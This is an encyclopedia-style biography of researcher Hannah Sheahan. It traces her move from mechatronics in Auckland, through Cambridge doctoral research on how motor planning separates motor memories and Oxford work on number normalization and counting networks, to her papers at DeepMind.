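# Hannah Sheahan: from human motor learning to Google DeepMind

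## Who is Hannah Sheahan, and what posts has she held?

Hannah Sheahan is a researcher from New Zealand who has worked in engineering, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. She trained as a mechatronics engineer in Auckland, earned a doctorate at the University of Cambridge on how people learn movements, and then went to the University of Oxford to study how people and computer models apply knowledge from one situation to another. By the end of 2021 she was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. There she was one of three equal first authors of a 2022 paper on training a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more) to write statements that people who disagree can accept. She has published some of her papers as Hannah R. Sheahan.

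The dates of her career come from several sources, including a thesis record, her doctoral supervisor's CV and the affiliations listed on papers. These sources agree well up to 2018, but later dates are less certain.

### Auckland

Sheahan explained why she chose engineering in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *Women in Engineering* series. The interview is undated, but she gave it as a PhD student, so it took place between 2014 and 2018. She said maths and physics caught her interest at high school because nobody had encouraged her to think and solve problems before. One maths teacher let her choose whatever homework she found difficult or interesting from the textbook. But a degree spent on numbers alone looked "a little dreary" to her, and engineering offered design as a creative outlet alongside the technical challenge. Her school careers adviser laughed at the plan and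 asked what a woman could do in engineering, but she enrolled anyway. She had never designed or tinkered with technology before, which she put down to differences in how girls and boys grow up, and she told other women in the same position not to let it put them off.

At the University of Auckland, Sheahan studied mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics and computing to build machines such as robots. While a student there, she worked with the engineer Claire Davies in 2011–2012 on the biomechanics (the mechanics of the body's joints and muscles) of hereditary spastic paraparesis, a group of inherited disorders in which the legs grow stiff and weak. She did the project as a summer student or research assistant, not as a degree thesis.

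Davies supervised Auckland students on technology for people with disabilities and illnesses. Their projects included a standing frame for people with paraplegia, a feeding device for people with quadriplegia, and a system that turned ultrasound into audible sound to warn of obstacles. In the Cambridge interview, Sheahan named Davies, her previous supervisor, as one of her role models. The Auckland project shows that she was interested in movement disorders before she was interested in the brain. She started with the mechanics of the legs and turned to the control of movement only at Cambridge.

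### Cambridge

Sheahan moved from New Zealand to Cambridge in 2014 to start a PhD in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, a group in the engineering department that studies learning in brains and machines. A Cambridge-Rutherford Memorial Scholarship paid for it. According to the Cambridge Trust's *Cambridge Rutherford Memorial Scholarship* page, the trust offers the award with the Rutherford Foundation, which has New Zealand government support and funds early-career researchers. The scholarship is open to New Zealanders applying for a doctorate in science, technology or the humanities.

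Her supervisor was Daniel Wolpert, who qualified in medicine before turning to the physiology of movement. He was a professor of engineering at Cambridge from 2005 to 2018 and then became professor of neuroscience at Columbia University. Much of his research treats movement as a computational problem, in which the brain must choose muscle commands using noisy, delayed information from the senses. Sheahan's co-authors included two of his postdoctoral researchers, David Franklin and James Ingram, and a fellow PhD student, Mohsen Sadeghi.

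Sheahan's doctorate was on motor learning, the process by which practice changes how the brain controls movement. In the interview she said that she used robots to see how people learn to move in "new physics environments". In a typical experiment of this kind, a volunteer holds the handle of a robot arm and reaches for a target while the robot pushes the hand off course. The first reaches bend, but they straighten with practice because the brain learns to send commands that cancel the push in advance. What the brain retains of the learned movement and can call up later is a motor memory. If the robot alternates between left and right pushes across reaches, people usually learn to counter neither, because practice against one undoes practice against the other. Researchers call this interference.

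Sheahan's work on interference draws on the idea of a neural state, which is the pattern of activity across a group of neurons at one moment. If a researcher recorded a hundred neurons at once, the neural state would be a list of a hundred numbers, each showing how strongly one neuron was firing. The list would change as the person planned and made a movement. Mathematically, each list is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, and a movement traces a path through that space. Two reaches can look identical while the neural states behind them differ, for instance because the person intends to do something different afterwards. In her thesis, *The role of planning in motor learning* (2018), Sheahan argued that such differences in planning are enough to stop two opposing skills from interfering with each other.

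She also said in the interview that once scientists know more about how the brain learns to control movement, engineers may be able to design technology that helps people overcome differences in their physical abilities. She wanted her work to improve both physical function and access to society for people with motor disabilities, and she saw her own success as a woman in engineering as a challenge to inequality. Engineering, she said, offers "a toolkit of skills to help design a different world". Helping people with disabilities was a long-term aim, and the abstract of her thesis is about basic mechanisms of learning and mentions no patient group or device.

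Cambridge's repository dates Sheahan's thesis to 28 September 2018 and lists Wolpert as her advisor. Wolpert's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as a PhD student from 2014 to 2019, a year longer than the thesis date suggests. Universities often confer a degree some months after the student submits the thesis, which could explain the difference.

### Oxford

The main evidence for her next post is her entry in Neurotree, an online database of who trained whom in academic research. It lists her as a postdoctoral researcher with Christopher Summerfield from 2018, and in Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology from 2018 to 2020. Registered users can edit Neurotree, so its dates deserve some caution. Other evidence supports the start date, since by 2019 Sheahan had published a paper with Summerfield and another colleague, Luyckx, on the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of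 the brain. The end date is less certain because the same Neurotree entry gives no final year for her position with Summerfield.

Summerfield is professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and leads a group on human learning and decision-making. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* page also lists him as a research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. His group uses neural networks as theories of how people learn, as objects of study, and as tools to help people learn faster or find agreement. Sheahan's later career touches on all three uses.

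A neural network is a computer model made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total, for example one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the inputs and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the connection strengths. To train the network, a researcher feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and has the computer adjust every strength slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network may do the task well, although no programmer wrote a rule for it. A recurrent network also has connections that carry information forward from earlier inputs, so it can process sequences.

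At any moment, the outputs of a network's units form a list of numbers, just as the activity of neurons does. A researcher can therefore give a person and a network the same task and test whether the two develop similar patterns of activity. Sheahan began making this comparison at Oxford, but she had already used the idea of a neural state at Cambridge.

Her main question in Oxford was generalization, which means applying what was learned in one situation to a new one. People who can count apples can also count objects they have never seen before, but neural networks often can't. In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary image-recognition network could count the letters it had trained on almost perfectly but did much worse on other letters. In motor learning, a researcher studying generalization may ask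 whether practice with one tool helps a person use another. Sheahan had already worked on that problem in a 2019 paper on tool use with Sadeghi, Ingram and Wolpert. The move from Cambridge to Oxford therefore changed her methods and subject matter more than the kind of question she asked.

Her engineering training remained useful too. Sheahan's public code on GitHub includes software she wrote for running psychology experiments online in Unity, a program for making video games. She used it to build a navigation game. Another program generates three-dimensional objects in families and sub-families, so that people and neural networks can learn to sort the same objects. She has also posted simulations of how simple networks learn and the code for her 2021 paper comparing human brain signals with recurrent networks.

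### DeepMind

Sheahan's first known paper from DeepMind is *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, December 2021), a study of how well people judge wildlife photographs when an AI system hands the decision over to them. The paper lists DeepMind as her affiliation and gives an email address at the company. Two of her co-authors, from Harvard University and Google Brain, have a footnote saying they did the work at DeepMind. Sheahan has no such footnote, which suggests that she was an ordinary member of staff.

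Together with Neurotree's end date for Oxford, this puts her arrival between 2020 and December 2021. She had probably joined some months before the paper appeared, since experiments with human participants take time to design, run and write up, but a more exact date would be a guess.

Summerfield may have been the link between the two posts. An older version of his University of Oxford page lists him as both a professor and a staff scientist at DeepMind, and he was one of Sheahan's co-authors at the company. She could therefore still work with him after leaving the university, but this overlap does not show how she got the job.

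Two papers from 2022 confirm the post by listing DeepMind as Sheahan's affiliation. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues, February 2022) introduced a neural network for very long sequences of text, images or music, and she was one of its fifteen authors. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, November 2022) lists her third among three equal first authors. Neither paper gives her job title, so "researcher" is the most exact description they support.

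Her most recent paper from the company, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues), extended the research on agreement and appeared in *Science* in October 2024. Her affiliation on the paper is Google DeepMind, London. DeepMind, her existing employer, took that longer name in 2023, when Google merged it with its Google Brain team.

It is less clear whether Sheahan still worked there when the *Science* paper came out. DeepMind's web page for the paper puts an asterisk, meaning "External author", after her name and those of Summerfield, David Parkes and Teddy Collins. The asterisk probably marks people who were not on the company's staff when the page was written or last edited. A second employer could explain it for Summerfield and Parkes, who also have university addresses in *Science*, but Sheahan and Collins have no address there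 other than Google DeepMind, and Matthew Botvinick has a second address at Yale Law School and no asterisk. If the asterisk does mark people who were not on staff, Sheahan had left by the time of the last edit, though its date is unknown.

Her printed affiliation in *Science* does not rule this out. Authors often list the institution where they did the work, even if they have since left. For example, the counting study by Thompson and colleagues came out in May 2024 with Oxford as Sheahan's only affiliation, more than two years after she began publishing from DeepMind.

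On the other side, DBLP, a computer science bibliography, gives her affiliation as Google DeepMind, London, on its *Hannah Sheahan* page. The page was last updated on 17 June 2025, but her employment may not have been checked then. Its newest papers are from 2022, as are those on the *Sheahan, Hannah* page of the ML Anthology, a similar listing for machine learning, so the affiliation could be left over from around that time. DeepMind's own asterisk is also a good reason to doubt that the DBLP listing was still correct in June 2025.

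## What did her doctoral research show about how people learn movements?

In her doctoral research, Sheahan studied what allows people to overcome interference when a robot switches at random between pushing their hand in two opposite directions. She found that people can learn to counteract both pushes if they plan a different follow-up movement for each, even if they never make it. She concluded that motor memories are tied to the neural state behind a movement rather than the physical state of the arm. She measured hand movements and forces but not brain activity, so the evidence about neurons comes from other laboratories.

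### Why opposite pushes cancel out

Sheahan, Franklin and Wolpert (2016), in *Motor Planning, Not Execution, Separates Motor Memories*, used a robot arm that pushed at right angles to the hand's motion, and harder the faster the hand moved. If the hand moves right at speed *v*ₓ and away from the body at speed *v*ᵧ, the push is

*F*ₓ = *b* × *v*ᵧ and *F*ᵧ = −*b* × *v*ₓ

where *b* is +15 newton-seconds per metre for a clockwise push and −15 for a counter-clockwise one. Take a reach straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. The clockwise push is 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 newtons to the right, roughly the weight of a 750-gram bag, and the counter-clockwise push is 7.5 newtons to the left. A reach starts and ends at rest, so the push rises and falls with the hand's speed. A person can't cancel it by leaning steadily to one side, and has to produce a force that rises and falls with it.

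Interference makes sense if learning is a series of small adjustments to a motor memory, one after each reach, as O'Shea and Shenoy (2016) described it in *The Importance of Planning in Motor Learning*, a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*. Suppose a push to the right makes the brain add half a newton of leftward force to its next command, and a push to the left makes it add half a newton of rightward force. If the two pushes come equally often in random order, the adjustments cancel, and even after a thousand reaches the person has not learned to counter either push.

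Earlier experiments had found that warning people which push was coming, using a fixed signal such as a colour, barely reduced interference. In 2015 Franklin, Wolpert and their colleague Ian Howard instead paired each push with a different follow-through, a second movement straight after the first, like the swing of a tennis player's arm after hitting the ball. People then learned both pushes, even though the first part of the movement was the same for each. When the researchers only showed the target for the second movement and nobody moved to it, people learned nothing. This left open whether the follow-through helped because people made it or because they planned it.

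To answer that, Sheahan had to measure learning by more than the straightness of a reach, because people can also resist a push by tensing opposing muscles, which stiffens the arm against pushes from either side. She mixed in channel trials, in which the robot stopped pushing and held the hand to a straight line between two simulated walls. The walls were stiff enough that 6 newtons of sideways force would move the hand only about a millimetre. Any force against them came from the volunteer trying to cancel the push they expected.

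Sheahan and colleagues compared this force with the force needed to cancel the push perfectly at each moment of the reach. They fitted a line to the two sets of values, and its slope gave the percentage of compensation. At 40%, for example, a person moving at 0.5 metres per second would press with about 3 newtons where 7.5 were needed. The researchers also switched the push off at the end to see whether people veered the other way, which happens if they have learned to cancel the push but not if they have only stiffened the arm.

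### Planning a movement without making it

The 2016 experiment had 24 right-handed volunteers in four groups of six. Each person reached 12 centimetres from one of four starting points to a central target, and the robot pushed only during this reach. A second target could appear 10 centimetres beyond the first, at 45 degrees to the left or right, and its side always matched the direction of the push. Every group did 1,200 reaches with a push, and the groups differed in what happened to the second target on those reaches.

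| Group | Second target | Second reach | Compensation on channel trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full follow-through | Visible from the start | Planned and made | About 40% |
| No follow-through | Visible from the start | Neither planned nor made | No significant increase (*p* = 0.788) |
| Execution only | Appeared after 10 cm of the first reach | Made, but not planned in advance | No significant increase (*p* = 0.638) |
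| Planning only | Visible at first, vanished after 6 cm | Planned, but not made | About 40% |

On channel trials, which made up a third of the planning-only group's total, the second target stayed on and participants had to continue to it. They couldn't tell in advance which trials these would be, so it made sense to prepare both movements every time, even though they would usually have to abandon the second. They never followed through after a reach with a push, yet they learned to cancel both pushes (*p* < 0.001) and showed clear aftereffects. Their learning did not differ significantly from that of the full follow-through group (*p* = 0.901), but with six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

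The execution-only group's reaches became straighter, but compensation did not rise significantly and there were no aftereffects. Sheahan and colleagues attributed the improvement to stiffer arms.

This comparison had a possible flaw. The execution-only group practised with a target that appeared late but saw it from the start on channel trials, so they might have learned something they could use only when the target appeared late. The researchers therefore ran another group with extra channel trials, in which the target appeared at any time from 300 milliseconds before the starting tone to 400 milliseconds after it. This group showed no significant learning either (*p* = 0.448), and when the target appeared made no obvious difference. This control helps address the flaw, but the published statistics imply that it had only four participants.

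Planning a turn might also change the first reach. If people curved slightly left before a left turn, each push would be paired with a different arm movement, and the result would be much less interesting. *Future movement plans interact in sequential arm movements* (2024) later reported that the next reach altered the curve of the current one when people planned the two at overlapping times. Sheahan and colleagues had checked for such differences by comparing reaches to the left and right second targets before the pushes began. Only one of their 18 tests showed a significant difference, of 1.9 millimetres in path length, and it was in the no follow-through group, which learned nothing. Differences in the first reach are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

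All three authors designed the experiment, analysed the data and wrote the paper, and Sheahan collected the data. Franklin, by then at the Technical University of Munich, had already worked on the problem in the 2015 follow-through study.

### Imagining the next movement

People in the planning-only group expected they might have to follow through. Sheahan next tested whether the effect would persist if people knew from the start that they would not follow through. She published this experiment in 2018 with James Ingram, Goda Žalalytė and Wolpert. Sheahan, Ingram and Wolpert designed it, Sheahan and Žalalytė ran it, and Sheahan did the analysis and wrote the first draft.

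The robot, pushes and targets were the same as before, but now a blue central target meant that people should stop there. One group of 16 imagined continuing to the second target, and pressed a button with the left hand when the imagined movement ended. The button was the same for both sides, so pressing it could not help separate the two pushes. Another 16 people stopped at the blue target and just waited for about as long as a follow-through took. Both groups kept their eyes on the central target. On channel trials the target was grey, and everyone made the full movement.

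Compensation rose by 21.8 percentage points in the imagery group (*p* < 0.001). It rose by 5.1 points in the group that only waited, but this was not significant (*p* = 0.24). Sheahan compared these results with those of the full follow-through and planning-only groups from 2016, with two more people added to each, which gained 42.9 and 41.9 points. Imagining the follow-through therefore seemed about half as effective as planning or making it.

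But this comparison put the imagery group at a disadvantage, because they had practised stopping and were tested on the full movement. Half of each group therefore did further channel trials in which they stopped at the central target, as they had in practice. On these trials, compensation was 34.0% with imagery and 10.0% without (*p* = 0.015), and the imagery group's level was not significantly below that of the follow-through and planning groups. Much of the apparent weakness of imagery thus came from incomplete transfer between imagined and real follow-throughs, which suggests that the brain prepares for them in overlapping but not identical ways.

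Another eight people did the imagery task with their eyes free to move and gained 17.2 points, so the rule about eye movements probably made little difference. It is harder to know what people were imagining. Sheahan replaced one member of the waiting group who admitted to imagining the follow-throughs. The instruction to use imagery clearly had an effect, but among the people who received it, those who rated themselves better at imagery did not learn more.

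*The role of planning in motor learning* also covers how motor memories decay. Sheahan found that the principle that separates these memories did not appear to explain how they fade, which limits the scope of her main idea. She also simulated how the brain might divide a long series of movements into chunks that it plans as units. She hypothesized that chunks save effort in representing motor commands, and examined what this would mean for learning several pushes at once.

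### The case for neural states

Sheahan's explanation draws on a view of the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement, as a dynamical system, meaning that its present state determines how it will change next. Planning sets the starting value of the neural state *x*, and the circuit then changes *x* according to the rule d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*). The command to the muscles at each moment depends on *x*. Two plans with different starting values can therefore send the neural state along different paths, even while the hand moves along the same path.

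This is possible because the motor cortex has far more neurons than the body has muscles. For example, if two neurons drive one muscle with a force equal to the sum of their activity, the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both produce a force of 4, and the arm looks the same in either state. But the brain could learn to add leftward force in one state and rightward force in the other. O'Shea and Shenoy compared this to a mountain biker who wants to learn a backflip without spoiling an ordinary jump. If the biker builds a second ramp with its own starting point, changing one ramp doesn't affect the other.

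Sheahan and colleagues proposed that anything that produces different neural states in motor areas will help to separate memories. This would explain why follow-throughs, preceding movements and movements of the other arm all reduce interference, while a colour on a screen barely does. They also predicted that people might learn opposite pushes on identical reaches if they had a long time to prepare for one and no time to prepare for the other. The proposal's weakness is that it can become circular without recordings of neurons, because one can say that any cue that works must have changed the neural state and any cue that fails must not have.

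There was also a dispute about priority. In 2012 Hirashima and Nozaki had people reach to two targets while the display rotated the view of the hand in opposite directions. The hand made the same movement for both targets, but people still learned opposite pushes. They concluded that different plans had kept the memories apart. Sheahan and colleagues objected that when people see the hand in one place and feel it in another, the brain estimates a position in between, so the two memories might belong to two perceived positions of the hand. They added that aiming at different targets is not the same as having different plans, because two plans can share the same opening movement.

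The objection seems fair, and the 2016 design avoids it because participants saw their hand in its true position and aimed first for the same central target. But the 2012 study had already shown that identical arm movements can be associated with different memories. Sheahan's advance was to separate planning from both perceived position and execution.

### Evidence from later experiments

The account assumes that planning a different second movement changes brain activity before the first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence*, using three monkeys that memorised two targets and then reached to them in order. Hand paths in the first reach did not differ significantly with the second target. But before the signal to move, 46% of the 162 neurons recorded with implanted arrays fired differently depending on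 whether the second target lay clockwise or counter-clockwise from the first, as did 30% of the 322 neurons recorded with single electrodes.

Recordings have given mixed results. *Separability of Human Motor Memories during reaching adaptation with force cues* (2022) cites earlier work in which combined movements did not seem to change preparatory activity. The way the monkeys learned the sequence may matter. Wang and colleagues showed both targets at once, which they thought would encourage a monkey to plan the whole sequence in advance. Sheahan's successful groups also saw both targets before they moved. The 2022 study also found that people could separate motor memories by resisting different background forces before similar reaches. That would fit a theory based on neural states better than one based only on plans for where the hand will go.

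In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons while two monkeys learned to reach against sideways pushes. The team included both writers of the 2016 commentary, which had called for monkey experiments of this kind. After a monkey learned to reach against a push at one target, its preparatory activity shifted in the same direction for all 12 targets, including those where its reaches had not changed. The shift remained after the monkeys went back to reaching normally, and they then relearned the same push faster. The researchers suggested that each shift acts as an index, or label, for a motor memory.

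Sun and colleagues also tried the classic interference task, with opposite pushes in random order at a single target. The monkeys learned neither push, and their preparatory states for the two did not separate. When they practised one push at a time, they learned both, and the states moved in nearly opposite directions. Sheahan's account predicts this pattern, but the experiment is a weak test of her account. The monkeys could not know which push was coming, so they had no basis for preparing differently. Each monkey also did only one session, and the task did not include follow-throughs. A direct test would record neurons during Sheahan's planning-only task and check whether the states separate as learning begins.

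Two other studies support the idea that preparatory activity carries traces of learning, but neither tests whether different plans keep opposing memories apart. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025), monkeys' neural states before a reach differed depending on whether a push would follow. The difference was larger when the researchers disrupted signals from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to correct movements. *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* used simulated networks to study faster relearning, and traced it to preparatory activity left over from the first round of learning.

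In people, researchers have extended the principle beyond the direction of the next movement. In *Decision uncertainty as a context for motor memory*, Ogasa, Yokoi and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They paired one push with easy judgements and the opposite push with hard ones, and people partly learned both. In one experiment, 14 people made the same first reach, then followed through to the left or right to show their answer. The push depended on the difficulty of the judgement, not the direction of the follow-through. The learning carried over to trials in which people were signalled to stop after the first reach. People can thus keep separate memories for the same planned movement, depending on whether it follows a confident decision or a doubtful one.

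The imagery result has also held up, but there is a new question about its cause. In *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action*, Gippert, Shih and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Sheahan's volunteers might have planned the whole sequence and dropped the last part just before imagining it, which would make her imagery experiment another version of the planning experiment. To avoid this, they had people imagine a movement before the real reach instead of after it. With 20 people in each group, those who imagined the earlier movement learned to cancel opposite pushes much better than those who only saw a cue, though less well than those who made the movement. So imagery can separate memories without an abandoned follow-through, but this result doesn't show whether Sheahan's volunteers had planned and abandoned one.

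A related experiment shows why such studies need a group that does not use imagery. In *Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Proceeds in Absence of Movement Execution* (2023), Pawlowsky, Thénault and Bernier had 30 people imagine a reach while a cursor veered off course on a screen. Their next real reach shifted in response, but it also shifted when they watched the cursor while making a small unrelated movement meant to prevent imagery. Sheahan guarded against this problem with a waiting group, which saw the same targets and did not learn significantly.

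The most recent test found no sign of separate plans in the human brain. Caraballo and Kim (October 2026), in *Dissociating neural representations of multiple learned sensorimotor mappings*, scanned 33 people who had learned to correct for a cursor that veered 30 degrees clockwise or counter-clockwise. The researchers then arranged the targets so that both corrections required the same hand movement, and trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which correction a person was planning. The program did no better than chance in any region they examined. The same method did only slightly better at identifying the direction of actual hand movements, with 54.2% accuracy in the best region, compared with 50% for chance.

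This is only weak evidence against Sheahan's account. Caraballo and Kim had about 30 to 36 trials per condition, and warned that this might be too few to detect a subtle difference between plans. Their volunteers also moved as soon as the target appeared, so the scanner could not separate planning from movement. Sheahan's volunteers had to wait 300 milliseconds for the signal to move.

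## What did she study in Oxford about generalization?

At Oxford, Sheahan studied how people and neural networks transfer the ideas of "more" and "less" from one range of numbers to another. She and Fabrice Luyckx were equal first authors of a 2021 paper on this in *Neuron*, written with Stephanie Nelli, Clemens Teupe and Summerfield. They found that human brain signals and a trained network both represented numbers along parallel lines, one for each range. Sheahan also helped develop a theory of how the brain learns relations among objects, and neural networks based on it that counted unfamiliar things.

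### More and less in different ranges

Twenty kilometres an hour is fast for a marathon runner but slow for a sprinter, so a person using the word "fast" has to judge speed relative to the context. The *Neuron* paper studied a simple version of this problem, using numbers.

Luyckx ran the human experiment and gave what is evidently an early account of it in a doctoral thesis, *Seeing the forest through the trees* (2020), calling the results preliminary. Volunteers watched a stream of two-digit numbers. When a coloured number appeared, they pressed one key if it was greater than the last coloured number and another if it was smaller. Two to four white numbers appeared between the coloured ones, and volunteers pressed the space bar if a white number matched the last coloured number, a task meant to hold their attention. The coloured numbers ran from 25 to 35 in some blocks, 30 to 40 in others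 and 25 to 40 in the rest, with a different colour for each range.

The 38 people in the analysis compared the numbers correctly 94% of the time. They did better when a number was far from the middle of its range, which suggests that they used the range as well as the previous number. Knowing the range would help anyone who forgot the previous number. If every number from 25 to 35 is equally likely and none comes twice in a row, a person who answers "more" above 30, "less" below 30 and guesses at 30 will be right 77% of the time. Dividing at 32.5, the middle of all the numbers in the experiment, would give 72%.

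During the task, electroencephalography (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity through 61 electrodes on the scalp. Luyckx averaged the signals for each number in each range, which gave 38 patterns, and measured how much each pair of patterns differed. A statistical method then placed the patterns as points in a three-dimensional space, with similar ones close together.

Between about 500 and 800 milliseconds after a number appeared, the points formed three roughly parallel lines, arranged like the long edges of a triangular prism. Numbers ran from low to high along each line, and the lines were nearly equal in length. If the signals had followed absolute size, the line for 25–40 would have been one and a half times as long as the others, because it covers 15 steps instead of 10. When Luyckx let the lengths vary freely, the 25–40 line was only about 6% longer in the best fit.

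The fitted lines were close to parallel on average, but the statistical test only ruled out lines at right angles, so lines 45 degrees apart could also have passed it. To check whether the colours had kept the ranges apart, Luyckx trained a program to recognize the ranges from the signals for white numbers alone. The program then recognized the ranges of coloured numbers better than chance. Colour was therefore probably not the whole explanation, although Luyckx warned that similar timing might have helped the program.

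### What normalization gains and loses

Researchers call this kind of rescaling normalization. It can begin by subtracting the average of each range from the numbers in it. For example, the ranges 1–5 and 11–15 have averages of 3 and 13. After subtraction, both run from −2 to +2, and 5 and 15 both become +2. The rule "positive means large" now works for either range.

Subtraction is not enough when one range is wider than another, because the wider one still spreads further from zero. Dividing by half the width solves this:

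*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *h*

where *x* is the number, *m* is the average of its range and *h* is half the range's width. With this formula, 35 becomes +1 in the range 25–35, 0 in 30–40 and about +0.33 in 25–40.

Normalization removes absolute size, since +2 alone could represent 5 or 15. But the brain signals kept this information because each range had its own line. A point's position along a line shows relative size, and the line it lies on shows the range. The ranges stayed separate, like the motor memories in Sheahan's doctoral research, but they shared a direction for "more", which would allow knowledge to transfer between them. Normalization can still mislead someone who mistakes the context, since 34 is high in the range 25–35 but slightly below average in 30–40.

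The EEG evidence can't show precisely where in the brain the rescaling happens. In *Hierarchical representations of relative numerical magnitudes in the human frontoparietal cortex*, Kido, Yotsumoto and Hayashi used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates activity much more precisely, to test whether the brain's response to number follows a fixed scale or adjusts to the range in use. They found representations of relative magnitude in frontal and parietal regions, which supports the main idea of the *Neuron* paper.

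### The same task in a neural network

Sheahan and her co-authors also trained a recurrent network to classify each number as more or less than the previous one in the same context. In the paper's public code, summerfieldlab's *contextMagnitude*, each number has its own input unit. The input for 26 is therefore no more similar to the input for 27 than to the input for 40, and the network has to learn the order from the task. The code's description credits Luyckx with the human experiments, and Teupe had helped with the human study while Luyckx was writing the thesis. Sheahan posted the simulation code herself, so she was probably mainly responsible for the network.

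After training the network, the researchers examined its hidden units, which lie between its input and output. The units' activity formed parallel lines with the same centre and length, as the human signals had, although nobody had programmed a normalization rule.

To see what produced this arrangement, the researchers then varied whether each range came in its own block, whether an extra input identified the range, and how well the network retained earlier numbers. Luyckx reported that in early simulations the ranges separated only when the network received an explicit context signal. The lines became normalized when each range came in its own block. Removing some of the input during training, to imitate forgetting, made the network rely on the average of the range.

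These results show that practice at comparing numbers is enough to produce normalized lines. They are weaker evidence that brains and networks produce these lines in the same way, because different processes can lead to the same arrangement. The volunteers were adults who already knew their numbers, while the network started with no such knowledge. EEG also combines the activity of a great many neurons, so it can reveal the overall pattern but not the circuit behind it. A useful next test would be to mix the ranges at random for human volunteers. If people work like the network in the early simulations, their number lines should become less normalized.

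It is also unclear how far this kind of generalization extends. Luyckx noted that the experiment tested only "near transfer", since people did the same task with numbers throughout. An earlier experiment in the thesis went beyond numbers by having people learn how often different pictures gave a reward. Pictures that were rewarded more often produced brain signals resembling those for larger numbers, but the study did not test whether this shared pattern helped people learn.

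In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, Strock, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested the link between alignment and generalization by training a network in stages modelled on child development. The network generalized from quantities to written numerals specifically when its representations of the two became aligned. They also saw some generalization before they trained the network to match quantities with numerals, especially in comparisons involving the numeral 1. In *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing*, Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin (2026) compared human brains and artificial networks on rank order, such as first, second and third, rather than size, and reported convergent patterns.

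### A theory of the parietal cortex

The number study fits a broader theory that Summerfield, Luyckx and Sheahan proposed in a review, *Structure learning and the posterior parietal cortex*, in *Progress in Neurobiology* (2020). The theory separates the contents of a scene from its structure. Sheahan illustrated the difference with a picture of cats and bowls, which Thompson and colleagues later reprinted. The cats and bowls are the contents, and the structure is whether there are more cats than bowls and whether they stand in neat rows.

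Vision scientists distinguish a ventral stream, which runs along the lower side of the brain and helps identify objects, from a dorsal stream, which runs up to the parietal cortex and deals with space and action. Summerfield, Luyckx and Sheahan proposed that the dorsal stream also learns relations. On their account, the parietal cortex reduces complicated inputs to a few simple scales, such as few to many, left to right or bad to good. These scales can apply to things a person has never seen before. They suggested that primates first learn about structure by moving their eyes and reaching for objects, so signals that control movement also help the brain learn.

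The theory builds on an older, disputed proposal that the parietal cortex uses a common code for space, time and number. Luyckx discussed an experiment in which people compared numbers of dots or lengths of lines. The right parietal cortex carried information about both, but the experimenters found no evidence of a common scale. Other critics think the apparent overlap comes from working memory, which holds information for a task in progress. One of Luyckx's results fits that explanation, because the signals for white numbers, which participants didn't have to compare by size, did not reflect their magnitude.

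Later research gives the theory some support. *Posterior parietal cortex maps progress along routes sharing the same meta-structure* (2024) reported parietal neurons that fired in similar patterns on routes of the same shape, even when the routes required opposite series of actions. Mark and colleagues found that the entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory and navigation, represented a network of associations in a way that carried over to new sets of stimuli. The parietal cortex may therefore be one of several regions that represent structure separately from contents.

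### Counting unfamiliar objects

Jessica Thompson, a researcher in Summerfield's lab, led the work of turning this theory into a model that could count. Counting is a good test because the number of objects in a picture does not depend on what the objects are.

In *Learning to count visual objects by combining "what" and "where" in recurrent memory* (2023), Thompson, Sheahan and Summerfield described a first version of this work, which they had presented at a workshop in 2022. They trained a recurrent network to count two to six identical digits in a small image. The network received six partial glimpses of the image, each consisting of its pixels ("what") and its coordinates ("where").

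The network needs both the pixels and the coordinates because either can be ambiguous alone. Two glimpses of the digit 3 could show two objects or the same one twice, and the coordinates help to settle which. Two nearby glimpses could fall on one object or on two neighbours, and then the pixels help. The researchers trained the network to build a map of where the objects were before giving their number. It learned with the digits 0 to 4 and still scored over 96% on images with the digits 5 to 9 and new levels of brightness.

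In the larger 2024 study, Thompson and colleagues trained networks to count one to five copies of the letters B, C, D or E and tested them on F, G, H and J. In a harder version, the networks also had to ignore any copies of the letter A. The table gives accuracy on images with both new letters and new brightness, where guessing would score 20%.

| Network | Counting only | Counting while ignoring A |
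|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary image network, also trained to make a map | 90.7% | 33.6% |
| Network with "what" and "where" | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| The same network without "where" | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| The same network without "what" | 80.4% | 42.1% |

The network with both inputs clearly did best. In simple counting, however, training an ordinary network to make a map removed most of its disadvantage (second row), so separate inputs were not the only way to generalize well. They mattered much more when there were letters to ignore, but even then the network needed earlier training in telling the target letters from A. When Thompson and colleagues left out that stage, accuracy on the harder task fell to 42.9%.

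Thompson and colleagues also helped the network find the objects. They generated its glimpses from a map centred on the items and made sure it glimpsed every item at least once, which solved part of the counting problem in advance. The letter to ignore was always A, so they did not test whether the network could ignore an unfamiliar distraction.

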